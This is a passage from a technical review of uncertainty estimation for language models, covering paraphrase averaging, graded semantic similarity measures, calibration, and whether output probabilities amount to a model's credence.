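To measure uncertainty, they turned each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its similarity to the other answers, then added up the variances of those numbers. This total is exactly the average variance within a paraphrase plus the variance between the paraphrases' averages. If Paris is 1 and Rome is 0 in the example above, the total variance is 0.24, of which 0.18 is within paraphrases and 0.06 is between them. The sensitivity ratio is the share of the total that is between paraphrases, here 0.06/0.24, or 0.25.

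These are the AUROCs for GPT-3.5.

| Questions and measure | Six answers, one wording | Six answers, six wordings | Twelve answers, one wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, total variance | 0.790 | 0.849 | 0.835 |
| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.756 | 0.803 | 0.801 |
| Natural Questions, total variance | 0.668 | 0.696 | 0.692 |
| Natural Questions, semantic entropy | 0.602 | 0.620 | 0.611 |

Using six wordings worked at least as well as doubling the number of samples from one wording. It did not lower accuracy, whereas changing the temperature improved AUROC only when it also lowered accuracy.

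Cox and colleagues call these results calibration, but AUROC measures discrimination, and total variance is not a probability. The experiment therefore shows that varying the question helps to identify wrong answers, but it does not show that the averaged probabilities are calibrated.

They also compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters each, using 12 answers per question.

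| Model and questions | AUROC, one wording | AUROC, six wordings | Sensitivity ratio, two wordings | Sensitivity ratio, six wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, TriviaQA | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.340 | 0.528 |
| Chat, TriviaQA | 0.792 | 0.836 | 0.380 | 0.535 |
| Base, Natural Questions | 0.778 | 0.779 | 0.255 | 0.534 |
| Chat, Natural Questions | 0.681 | 0.731 | 0.321 | 0.546 |

Paraphrasing helped the chat model much more than the base model. The chat model also had a higher sensitivity ratio, which Cox and colleagues take as evidence that training after the base stage makes a model more dependent on exact wording. For comparison, they estimate that a model that ignores wording would have a ratio of 0.167 with two wordings and 0.500 with six.

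The ratios are weak evidence for this. To avoid dividing by zero, the formula adds a small constant to the variance between wordings and twice that constant to the total variance. When all 12 answers agree, both variances are zero, so the ratio is 0.5. If the published ratios are averages over questions, a model whose answers agree more often would score higher with two wordings, even if wording had no effect. With six wordings, where this problem should largely disappear, the two models differ by only about 0.01.

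### From answers back to questions

In *Inv-Entropy*, Song, Ji and colleagues (2025) ask how varied the questions behind an answer could be, whereas the usual approach is to ask how varied the answers to a question are.

1. Generate nine paraphrases of the question, and collect answers to the original and to each paraphrase.
2. Measure the similarity between every pair of questions and every pair of answers.
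3. Start from one answer and move at random to another, with similar answers more likely. It is also possible to stay at the same answer.
4. Go to the question that produced the chosen answer, then move at random to a similar question in the same way.

The last two steps give a probability distribution over questions for each starting answer. Let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the probability of starting at the answer to question *i* and ending at question *i*. The uncertainty score is

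$$-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

averaged over repeated draws of the answers. It isn't an ordinary entropy, because each *p<sub>i</sub>* comes from a different distribution and they need not add up to one.

With GPT-3.5, this score had the highest AUROC on all five datasets.

| Dataset | Semantic entropy | Best earlier method | Inv-Entropy without the reversal | Inv-Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.579 | 0.734 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
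| SciQ | 0.679 | 0.726 | 0.681 | 0.740 |
| Natural Questions | 0.661 | 0.675 | 0.669 | 0.703 |
| MMLU | 0.518 | 0.648 | 0.710 | 0.780 |
| GSM8K | 0.589 | 0.678 | 0.650 | 0.695 |

Most results have a reported uncertainty of about 0.05, so only the lead over earlier methods on MMLU is clearly large. The reversal made almost no difference on TriviaQA. Semantic entropy did much worse there than in Cox and colleagues' test, where it reached 0.756 with the same family of models, so the comparison may understate how well it can do.

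Song and colleagues also report good Brier scores, but only after converting each uncertainty score to a probability with isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve to data about which answers were correct. The results therefore show that the uncertainty scores can be converted into useful probabilities, but don't show that the raw scores can be used as probabilities.

The method also depends on differences between the versions of a question. If all ten versions were equally similar, the last step would choose each with probability 1/10, whatever the answers were, and the score would be log 10, or 2.30 nats, for every question. With perfect paraphrases and a perfect measure of similarity, the method therefore could not detect any uncertainty. This may be why a rewriting method designed to produce more varied questions gave higher AUROCs than ordinary paraphrasing.

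### Are the paraphrases really equivalent?

Averaging over rewordings makes sense only if they ask the same thing. In Faghih and colleagues' study, automatic filters removed doubtful pairs of wordings, and human annotators then agreed that 92% to 98% of the pairs they checked asked the same thing. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded grading instructions, and annotators gave those pairs an average equivalence score of only 76 out of 100.

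A small rewording can change a question's meaning. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which "Which Lloyd Webber musical" becomes "What Lloyd Webber creation". The new question is broader, since not every creation is a musical.

Poor paraphrases can make calibration look better. Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, had Mistral-7B answer longer versions of science questions and used the share of the most common answer as its confidence. The ECE was 0.133, compared with 0.252 when using the model's own probabilities on the original questions, but accuracy fell from 74% to 60%. The Brier score, which reflects both calibration and accuracy, was slightly worse. Yang and colleagues suggest that some rewordings may have completely destroyed the question's meaning.

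Other questions are ambiguous. "When did the series The Office end?" could refer to the American or the British series. Many researchers ask a model to write several clarified versions of such a question, then compare the answers to them. The calculation is the same as for paraphrases, but the clarifications are meant to differ in meaning.

This explains some confusing terminology. Researchers often divide uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance or from the task itself. Cox and colleagues call the uncertainty epistemic when answers differ between paraphrases of a question, because a model that understood the question would not change its answer. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) calls it aleatoric when answers differ between clarifications, because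 the question was unclear. Taparia and colleagues call disagreement between paraphrases "input ambiguity", although asking the user to clarify won't help if the question was already clear.

Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, prove that failing to separate rewordings from different interpretations can create false ambiguity. If two clarifications mean the same thing but lead to different answers, the between-clarification part of the uncertainty is positive even though the question has only one interpretation. They instead group the clarifications by meaning, in effect applying a many-to-one meaning function to questions, and measure ambiguity from the groups without generating answers. This detected ambiguous questions slightly better than answer-based methods, with an average AUROC of 0.63 against 0.61, and used much less computation.

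With such groups, the entropy of the answers can be split into three parts. Let *J* be the interpretation that a wording expresses. Then

$$H(M) = H(M \mid W) + \bigl[H(M \mid J) - H(M \mid W)\bigr] + \bigl[H(M) - H(M \mid J)\bigr]$$

The first term is the uncertainty within a wording, the first bracket is the effect of rewording the question while keeping its interpretation fixed, and the last bracket is the effect of changing the interpretation. Only a large last bracket is a good reason to ask users what they meant.

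### Who decides the weights?

If all paraphrases are weighted equally, the average depends on which ones happen to be on the list. In the example, adding two near-copies of the third wording, each with Paris at 0.3, lowers the average for Paris from 0.60 to 0.48 and makes Rome the most probable answer.

The weights could instead reflect how often people use each wording. Herbold and Lemmerich treat a prompt as one of several ways a user might express what they want, such as "What is the capital of Scotland?" or just "capital scotland". With weights based on real use, the averaged distribution gives the share of users who would receive each answer. In the Paris example, if 80% of users chose the first wording and 10% chose each of the others, Paris would have a probability of 0.81.

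Another option is to learn the weights from questions with known answers. *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes a method that gives more weight to prompts that lead to correct predictions and penalizes relying too heavily on one prompt. This is reasonable if the goal is accuracy, but the weights no longer reflect how typical users word their questions.

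*Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Xin, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to combine an option's probabilities across paraphrases: a plain average, an average that gives more weight to paraphrases close to the original, and a cautious rule that takes the lowest probability under any wording. The cautious rule gives Paris 0.3 and Rome 0.1, which do not sum to 1 and so are not a probability distribution. A single bad paraphrase can also make an option's score too low.

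The theory also assumes that rewording a paraphrase produces the same distribution of wordings as rewording the original question. If this fails, two users who start from different wordings can get different averages, so the result still depends on how they asked.

### What does the average describe?

The averaged distribution exactly describes a system that picks a wording at random, according to the weights, and then answers it. It may not describe what the original model would predict from the meaning alone. If a model gives Paris probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 under three wordings, the calculation doesn't show that their average, 0.6, represents the model's prediction better than 0.9 or 0.3 does.

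Yang and colleagues offer the best argument that rewording can recover a probability inside the model. They consider a model that chooses between two answers, A and B, and always gives the more probable one. Each rewording slightly shifts the model's internal representation of the question, which may change the answer from A to B. If the effect of these shifts follows a standard logistic distribution, the share of rewordings that lead to A equals the probability the model would assign to A at the average representation.

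The result depends on how much the rewordings vary. Suppose the model's probability for A at the average representation is 0.73. Rewordings with half the assumed spread would lead to A 88% of the time, and those with twice the spread 62% of the time. The measured distributions were often close to logistic, but a different way of rewording could give a different confidence. Even rewordings that matched the assumed distribution exactly would only recover the model's probability, which may be poorly calibrated.

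### Can averaging make a calibrated model underconfident?

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions under two wordings. On each question, one of the wordings, not always the same one, helps the model recall what it knows, and it gives its answer a probability of 0.9. Under the other, it gives yes and no 0.5 each. The model is calibrated under each wording, because its answers at 0.9 are right 90% of the time and those at 0.5 are right half the time. Averaging the probabilities from the two wordings gives the favoured answer 0.7 on every question, but that answer is right 90% of the time.

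*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) proves that a weighted average of calibrated forecasts is underconfident, except in trivial cases. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) shows that, for a family of scoring rules, the degree of underconfidence is twice the average disagreement. In the example, each forecast is 0.2 from the average, so the disagreement, measured as the average squared distance, is 0.04. A confidence of 0.7 implies an expected Brier score of 0.21, but the actual score is 0.13. The difference is 0.08, which is twice 0.04.

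An alternative is logarithmic pooling, which raises each forecast to the power of its weight, multiplies the results, and rescales them to sum to 1. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends it for calibrated experts because it gives more influence to confident forecasts. In the example, logarithmic pooling raises the confidence from 0.70 to 0.75, which is still well below 0.90.

Defenders of averaging can reply that many chat models are overconfident. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review, cites evidence that averaging can improve the calibration of overconfident forecasts. Averaging would then be more useful for chat models than for base models that answer directly, which Nakkiran and colleagues found to be well calibrated.

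Some direct measurements support this reply. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) found that averaging over rephrased instructions lowered calibration error on three sets of robot tasks, and that the error generally kept falling as the number of instructions rose to 20. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) tested models on 7,731 facts, each stated in five ways. For Qwen3.5-9B, the calibration error fell from 0.114 with one wording to 0.034 with five.

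However, Kissling and colleagues' score differs from the averaged meaning distribution because it counts a wording as zero if its most probable answer differs from the final one. In the three-wording example, Paris would get (0.9 + 0.6 + 0)/3, or 0.50, instead of 0.60. This extra reduction suits overconfident models. Using the gap between the top two probabilities for a single wording as the score gave an error of 0.047 for the same model, so much of the improvement may come from lowering the confidence.

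The safest approach is to calibrate after averaging, using questions with known answers. Xin and colleagues do this with conformal prediction, which returns a set of options that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. This guarantee holds even if the averaged probabilities are not calibrated, but it applies to questions as a group, not to each one. If only the new questions are reworded, the guarantee also depends on their condition on paraphrases. In their tests, the sets shrank mostly because of a small model trained to predict the answers, while averaging over paraphrases mainly made the sets more stable.

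### Alternatives to averaging

Another option is to give the model several paraphrases of the question at once. When Faghih and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA, the share of correct answers rose for six of seven models, but some models also gave many more wrong answers. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9% to 12% and its wrong answers from 40% to 68%, because it declined to answer far less often.

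Developers can instead try to make the model itself less sensitive to wording, an approach that *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) distinguishes from methods applied after training. Qin, Wang and colleagues studied how combinations of words in a prompt affect a model's output in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026). Across 50 open models, they found that sensitivity was lower in larger models and after supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses). The fine-tuning result seems to conflict with Cox and colleagues' finding for Llama 2, but the chat version of Llama 2 was also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the two studies measure sensitivity differently.

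## What if sameness of meaning is a matter of degree?

Every meaning distribution calculated so far puts answers into separate classes. Suppose someone asks when the Titanic sank, and the model answers "1850" with probability 0.40, "1912" with probability 0.35 and "around 1912" with probability 0.25. "1912" entails "around 1912" but not the reverse, so a test of mutual entailment gives three classes. The most probable class is "1850", although the other two answers, which both give a date in or around 1912, have a combined probability of 0.60.

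A looser function could merge the last two answers, but it would have to put a boundary somewhere else, perhaps between "around 1912" and "1915". Every meaning function, whether one-to-one or many-to-one, treats all differences between classes as equal. For example, replacing "around 1912" with "1066" would leave the meaning confidence at 0.40 and the semantic entropy at 1.08 nats. Several researchers have therefore replaced the yes-or-no judgment with a degree of similarity.

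### Similarity graphs

*Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) treats a batch of answers as a graph, with each answer a point and each pair joined by a link. A small classifier estimates the probability that one answer entails the other, and the link's strength is the average of the probabilities in the two directions. Suppose a batch contains "1912", "around 1912" and "1850" once each, and the classifier gives a probability of 0.95 that "1912" entails "around 1912", 0.65 for the reverse, and 0 for every pair that includes "1850".

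| | "1912" | "around 1912" | "1850" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1912" | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| "around 1912" | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| "1850" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The sum of each row is that answer's degree, which is 1.8 for the first two answers and 1 for the third. Dividing each degree by the number of answers gives confidence scores of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.33.

Another score estimates how many meanings the batch contains. Let *W* be the table of similarities and *D* a table with the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The score is

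$$U = \sum_k \max(0, \mu_k)$$

where the μ<sub>*k*</sub> are the eigenvalues of *D*<sup>−1/2</sup>*WD*<sup>−1/2</sup>. Eigenvalues are numbers that summarise the structure of a matrix, and here each group of answers with no links to the rest contributes an eigenvalue of exactly 1. The three answers give 1, 1 and 0.11, so they count as 2.11 meanings. If the first two answers had a similarity of 1, the score would be exactly 2, and if they had a similarity of 0, it would be exactly 3.

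The score also works when the verdicts are not transitive. In the earlier example, "2000" matched both 1 January 2000 and 2 February 2000, but the two full dates did not match each other. No set of classes fits those verdicts, but the score computed from the graph is 1.5 meanings.

Lin and colleagues also use the graph to give each answer a position in space and score it by its distance from the centre of the batch. They call their raw confidence scores "hardly interpretable", since a distance-based score could be 10 or 0.4. Turning such scores into probabilities requires questions with known answers.

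### Kernel language entropy

Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, generalise semantic entropy itself. They scale a matrix of similarities so that its diagonal adds up to one, then put its eigenvalues λ<sub>*k*</sub> into the entropy formula as if they were probabilities:

$$\text{KLE} = -\sum_k \lambda_k \log \lambda_k$$

Physicists use the same formula, the von Neumann entropy, for mixtures of quantum states. Dividing the table above by 3 gives a matrix with eigenvalues of 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07, and an entropy of 0.85 nats. Semantic entropy would be 1.10 nats if each answer had its own class, and 0.64 nats if the first two shared one.

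The formula fails if an eigenvalue is negative, which can happen with an arbitrary table of similarities. The verdicts on the three dates, written as ones and zeros, have an eigenvalue of −0.41. Nikitin and colleagues avoid this with a heat kernel, which treats similarity like heat that starts at one answer and spreads along the links for a time *t*:

$$K = e^{-tL}, \qquad L = D - W$$

In their version, each direction adds 1 to the strength of a link if the classifier outputs entailment, 0.5 for neutral, and 0 for contradiction. "1912" and "around 1912" therefore have a link of strength 1.5. After scaling, the entropy of the three answers is 1.04 nats at the default setting of *t* = 0.3, but 0.76 at *t* = 1. The model's answers are the same in both cases and do not determine *t*. Nikitin and colleagues found that default settings ranked answers about as well as settings tuned on known answers,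 but the value of the entropy still depends on the settings.

### The expected loss of the best answer

Wang and Holmes start from what the user wants. They assume that a similarity score *u*(*a*, *s*) measures how useful answer *a* would be if *s* were the correct response. If the model's probabilities are the best available guide to the correct response, the system should give the answer with the highest expected similarity. The uncertainty is the expected loss that remains:

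$$R(x) = \min_a \sum_s P(s \mid x)\,\bigl[1 - u(a, s)\bigr]$$

Here is the calculation for the Titanic example, with the original probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25.

| Answer given | Expected similarity | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| "1912" | 0.35 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.55 | 0.45 |
| "around 1912" | 0.25 + 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.53 | 0.47 |
| "1850" | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The best answer is "1912", with an uncertainty of 0.45, although "1850" is the most probable of the three classes.

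Class-based measures are the special case in which every similarity is 0 or 1 and the judgments of sameness are transitive. The expected similarity of an answer is then the probability of its class, so the best answer has the most probable meaning, and the remaining loss is one minus the meaning confidence. Nikitin and colleagues prove that kernel language entropy likewise reduces to semantic entropy when each class has its own block of the matrix and every entry in the block is the probability of the class divided by the number of answers in it. The two entropies are equal because each block then has only one nonzero eigenvalue, the probability of the class.

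The table shows how each measure changes with the similarity between "1912" and "around 1912" when the batch contains each of the three answers once. The kernel row uses the simple scaled table, not the heat kernel.

| Graded measure | Similarity 0 | Similarity 0.8 | Similarity 1 | Class-based equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue sum | 3 | 2.11 | 2 | Number of classes |
| Degree score of "1912" | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.67 | Share of its class |
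| Kernel language entropy | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.64 | Semantic entropy |
| Smallest expected loss | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.33 | One minus meaning confidence |

Wang and Holmes see it as an advantage that their account singles out one way of combining similarities, where earlier work offered many. But their account moves the difficult choice into the similarity score. Suppose a model asked for the location of the Space Needle answers "Seattle" with probability 0.35, "Tacoma" with 0.35 and "A city in Washington" with 0.30. If the two cities have a similarity of 0 to each other and the vague answer has a similarity of 0.5 to each, the vague answer has an expected similarity of 0.65 and "Seattle" has 0.50. The system would therefore give the vague answer, which is less useful. The score has to reflect usefulness as well as closeness of meaning, so a vague answer should score low when the correct response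 is specific.

Sameness of meaning can be graded while keeping the meaning function. In *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026) first assign each string a meaning suited to the task, such as a number or a set of items, and then define a distance between meanings. The meaning distribution stays the same, and the distance determines the loss for a wrong answer. For the Titanic, the distance could be the error in years. If "around 1912" counts as 1912, the answer "1912" has an expected error of 0.40 × 62, or about 25 years. If the loss is the squared error instead, the best answer is the average, 1887, even though the model never gave that year.

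Tomov and colleagues also prove that, if there is one true answer, the smallest expected loss cannot exceed the average distance between the model's answers and the truth. When this loss is high, the answers must therefore be far from the truth on average. They can also be far from the truth when the loss is low, because the model may keep repeating the same mistake.

### Calibration without right and wrong answers

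Confidence calibration requires each answer to be either right or wrong. Wang and Holmes compare the expected loss with the actual loss instead. Let *a*\* be the answer that the system gives and *r* the reference. The model is calibrated if, for every value *v*,

$$E\bigl[1 - u(a^*, r) \mid R(x) = v\bigr] = v$$

Among questions with an expected loss of 0.45, for example, the answers should have an average loss of 0.45 when compared with the references. The average gap between the expected loss and the observed average loss is a version of ECE, and it is ordinary ECE if all similarities are 0 or 1.

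An expected loss of 0.45 is an average, though, not the probability of an event. One model's answers might be exactly right 55% of the time and completely wrong the rest of the time, while another model's answers might all have a similarity of 0.55 to the reference. Both models are calibrated at 0.45, but a user who needs an exact answer will get one from the first model 55% of the time and never from the second.

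A cut-off turns the similarity back into an event. In the Titanic example, the probability that the model's answer has a similarity of at least 0.8 to "1912" is 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60. This amounts to a meaning function with two meanings, "close enough to 1912" and "not close enough". The verdicts don't have to be transitive, because the function compares every string with the same answer. Wang and Holmes also state a stricter condition that covers all such events. For every candidate answer and every level of similarity, the model's responses and the references should reach that level of similarity to the candidate equally often within each group of questions.

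A useless similarity score can be perfectly calibrated, as can a constant meaning function. If every pair of texts has a similarity of 1, the expected and actual losses are both zero.

Wang and Holmes tested their measure on question answering, using GPT-4o mini to judge whether two answers were consistent. They scored a randomly drawn answer rather than the best one. Instruction tuning made Llama 3.1 70B's calibration only slightly worse on most datasets, but clearly worse on TruthfulQA, a dataset of common misconceptions. An earlier study of token probabilities had found that instruction tuning raised expected calibration error by 0.1 to 0.2.

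They also measured calibration for translation from English into Tamil and Kurdish, where two good translations rarely match. The average error was 0.083 for GPT-4o, 0.104 for GPT-4o mini and 0.303 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. They scored similarity with chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters, so these figures reflect wording as well as meaning.

### Long answers made of many claims

Long answers that agree on the main point but mention different supporting facts fail the test of mutual entailment. As Wang and Holmes point out, semantic entropy is then as high as if the model were completely uncertain of the answer. A similarity score based only on the answer to the question avoids this. If the supporting facts matter too, one can instead treat each claim as a separate yes-or-no meaning.

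Tomov and colleagues do this for questions with several correct answers and for summaries, which they break into relations such as "Paris is the capital of France". Let *p<sub>k</sub>* be the share of responses that include claim *k*, and let the distance between two responses be the number of claims that appear in only one of them. The best response contains every claim with a share of at least one half, and its expected loss is

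$$\sum_k \min(p_k,\, 1 - p_k)$$

In the earlier example of three long answers about the Space Needle, all three placed it in Seattle, two mentioned the World's Fair and two gave the height. The best response includes all three claims, and its expected loss is 0 + 1/3 + 1/3, or about 0.67 claims. If three answers to "Which oceans border the USA?" each name a different ocean, no claim's probability reaches one half, so the best response is the empty set, and the system in effect declines to answer.

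Unlike a similarity score, each share estimates the probability that a response will include the claim. But a model can leave out a claim for reasons other than uncertainty. If four of ten responses give the Space Needle's height as 605 feet, the share is 0.40 whether the other six say 500 feet or don't mention the height. A function with three values for each claim (asserted, contradicted or not mentioned) would distinguish these cases.

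Claims in the same response also depend on each other. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked long responses claim by claim against the web and measured semantic entropy for the unsupported claims. In four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, entropy was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a run. There were also far more of these later claims (10,900) than first ones (2,858). Chakrabarti attributes the lower entropy to the model building on what it has already written, so that after one false claim it can produce others with little apparent uncertainty. Low entropy for a later claim is therefore weak evidence that the claim is true.

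### Do graded measures find more errors?

The case for grading sameness of meaning is strongest when almost every response is in its own class. Ten responses in ten classes have an estimated semantic entropy of 2.30 nats whether they nearly agree or completely conflict, so the entropy cannot distinguish these cases. In *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) found that longer answers from Llama 3.1 tended to form more classes, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between length and the number of classes.

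They propose a graded score called semantic nearest neighbour entropy (SNNE):

$$\text{SNNE} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{u(s_i, s_j)/\tau}$$

where *n* is the number of responses and τ is an adjustable scale. For a suitable choice of similarities, the score equals the counting version of semantic entropy. With τ = 1 and the similarities in the first table, it is −1.71 for the three dates, compared with −1.55 for three unrelated answers. An entropy over classes cannot be negative, so the score is useful only for ranking.

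The table compares SNNE with the counting version of semantic entropy and the heat-kernel version of kernel language entropy (KLE). The figures for questions are average AUROCs over five datasets. The figures for summaries and translations are prediction rejection ratios, which are 1 if a score picks out the worst responses first and 0 if it does no better than chance.

| Model and task | Semantic entropy | KLE | SNNE |
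|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, questions | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Phi-3 mini, questions | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Phi-3 mini, summaries | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Phi-3 mini, translations | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

Grading sameness of meaning has by far its largest advantage for summaries. Part of SNNE's lead may arise because Nguyen and colleagues used word overlap both to measure similarity and to decide which answers to questions were correct. When an entailment classifier measured similarity instead, the result for summaries fell from 0.64 to 0.57, still well above that of semantic entropy.

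When Nguyen and colleagues tested KLE on questions, it did worse than semantic entropy for four of the six models and no better for the other two. This seems to contradict Nikitin and colleagues, whose heat kernel raised AUROC for Llama 2 70B Chat on all five of their datasets, for example from 0.74 to 0.87 on biomedical questions. But Nikitin and colleagues asked for complete sentences, while Nguyen and colleagues asked for answers as brief as possible. Longer answers are more likely to be similar without being equivalent, so there is more partial similarity for the kernel to measure.

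Tomov and colleagues provide the most recent comparison, which also shows the clearest split between tasks. They drew 20 responses per prompt from two Gemma 3 and two Qwen3 models. The table gives prediction rejection ratios averaged over the four models. The "task entropy" column uses the entropy of the task-specific meanings without accounting for the distances between them.

| Task | Smallest expected loss | Task entropy | Semantic entropy | KLE |
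|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia with one answer | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Questions with several answers | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Translation | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Summaries | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.00 | −0.02 |

For trivia, the distance adds nothing, as expected when an answer is either right or wrong. For summaries, only the expected loss was clearly better than chance. The researchers judged quality with separate scoring models, not with the distance used to compute the loss, so the loss's advantage on summaries and translation is not built into the test. KLE's failure on summaries shows that similarity helps only if it captures what matters for the task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) proposes another graded measure, which combines similarity with the model's confidence. In the same tests, this measure averaged 0.28 on translation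 but only 0.10 on summaries.

For answers about a sentence long, McCabe and colleagues found that two estimates of the number of meanings ranked above all but one of the other methods that need only the text of the answers. Those other methods included KLE and SNNE, and a count of meanings is much easier to interpret than either. But the result only partly supports sorting answers into classes, because McCabe and colleagues' own estimate uses Lin and colleagues' eigenvalue sum, which is graded. The variance measure that Cox and colleagues used to compare paraphrased questions relies on the same kind of graph as that sum.

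For short factual questions, a developer who uses classes loses at most a few points of AUROC in most of these comparisons and keeps a number that can be read as a probability. Two good translations or summaries seldom have exactly the same meaning, so for those a distance suited to the task is more useful than that probability.

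## Is a meaning probability a degree of belief or a probability of truth?

Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia answers Canberra with probability 0.70 and Sydney with probability 0.30. The 0.70 is the probability that the model will say Canberra. It need not be the strength of the model's belief, if it has beliefs. The same model might say yes 95% of the time when asked "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" The 0.70 is also not the probability that Canberra is the capital, which depends on the facts about Australia and on the evidence someone has about them.

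A meaning probability, a degree of belief and a probability of truth can agree. If a model is calibrated over meanings, its confidence in a meaning matches how often its answers are right across a set of questions. But the way a meaning distribution is computed doesn't ensure that they agree, so reading a meaning probability as a degree of belief or a probability of truth requires a further argument.

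### Building credence from ways of saying yes

Philosophers call the strength of a belief "credence". *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to calculate a model's credence in a statement *p* from its token probabilities. The method starts with the probability that the model assents when asked "Is it the case that *p*?" and corrects it in steps. Here are invented probabilities for the statement that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

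| Response | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.50 |
| "Yeah" | 0.06 |
| "Indeed" | 0.04 |
| "No" | 0.15 |
| "Not at all" | 0.05 |
| "As an AI, I can't address that" | 0.20 |

The first attempt equates credence with the probability of "Yes", which is 0.50. That is too low, because "Yeah" and "Indeed" agree with the statement too. A researcher could force the model to answer yes or no, but Hofweber and colleagues prefer not to, since this changes either the prompt or the model and they want a definition that applies to any model as it stands. They instead add up the probabilities of all the strings that express assent:

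$$a(p) = \sum_{s \in A} P(s \mid x_p)$$

Here *A* is the set of assenting strings and *x<sub>p</sub>* is the question about *p*. This is the same many-to-one sum as for any other meaning class, and it comes to 0.60. That is still too low, because the refusal takes up 0.20 of the probability and has nothing to do with Canberra. The last step therefore adds up the dissenting strings in the same way, which gives *d*(*p*) = 0.20, and compares the two:

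$$cr(p) = \frac{a(p)}{a(p) + d(p)}$$

The credence is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. The formula removes the residual class and rescales the rest. For practical use, Hofweber and colleagues suggest counting only "yes" and "no", which gives 0.50/0.65, or 0.77.

They leave out phrases such as "I am certain that *p*", although these clearly express assent. A model's expressions of certainty ought to match its credence, and comparing the two would be partly circular if those expressions helped to determine the credence. They also limit the definition to "revealed" belief, because if a model could lie, its answers would not reveal what it believes and the formula would give the wrong credence.

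The definition doesn't require the credences in a statement and its negation to add up to one. Hofweber and colleagues treat that requirement as a rule of rationality, which a model can break. Their argument comes from the philosopher James Joyce. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 that Canberra is the capital and 0.5 that it is not. The squared errors add up to 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 if Canberra is the capital and 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 if it isn't. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would give smaller totals in both cases, 0.32 and 0.72. Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate in every case. A meaning distribution, by contrast, adds up to one by construction, so its coherence is no evidence that the model is rational.

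### Does the formula measure strength of belief?

As in any meaning distribution, removing the residual class can hide how little probability the remaining classes had. A model that assents with probability 0.006 and dissents with probability 0.002 also gets a credence of 0.75, so anyone using the formula should report the combined probability of assent and dissent as well.

Leaving out expressions of certainty causes a similar problem. Suppose a model generates "Yes" with probability 0.09, "No" with probability 0.01 and "Probably, but I'm not sure" with probability 0.90. The formula uses only the first two responses, which hold a tenth of the probability, to give a credence of 0.90. It ignores the response that most directly expresses how strong the belief is.

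The shortcut with "yes" and "no" can misclassify an answer if it uses only the first token. For example, "No doubt about it" begins with "No" but agrees with the statement.

A deeper difficulty is that the formula doesn't measure how firmly a model holds a belief. Hofweber and colleagues explain that a stronger belief should be harder to give up when new evidence appears, but the formula uses only the answer to one question. Two models could both have a credence of 0.95 in the answer "Canberra", and one might abandon it as soon as the user objects. A researcher could test whether the credences predict such changes, but the definition alone doesn't establish that they do.

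Hofweber and colleagues also doubt that every model has beliefs to measure. A belief is defective if it is false, unlike something merely imagined. The internal states of a base model serve to predict text, so a false representation that helps with prediction is not defective. They conclude that base models generally have no beliefs, even if they represent the world. Training a model to be truthful can make truth part of the purpose of its internal states. Connecting it to a camera or training it on text selected for being true might do the same. They concede that human raters can only reward what the raters think is true.

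### What training makes the probabilities represent

The models that pass this test for belief may be the ones whose probabilities are least suited to measuring belief. Wagner and Abend explain why with the example of a coin that lands on heads 60% of the time.

| Task | Best output |
|---|---|
| Continue a text about a coin toss as people would | "Heads" as often as people write it, perhaps 80% of the time |
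| Guess the result of one toss | "Heads" every time |
| Report the chance of heads | The text "60%" |

They call the corresponding distributions the completion, response and event distributions. Base training targets the completion distribution. Training on good responses, and especially on human preferences, targets the response distribution, because a model is right most often if it always gives the more likely answer.

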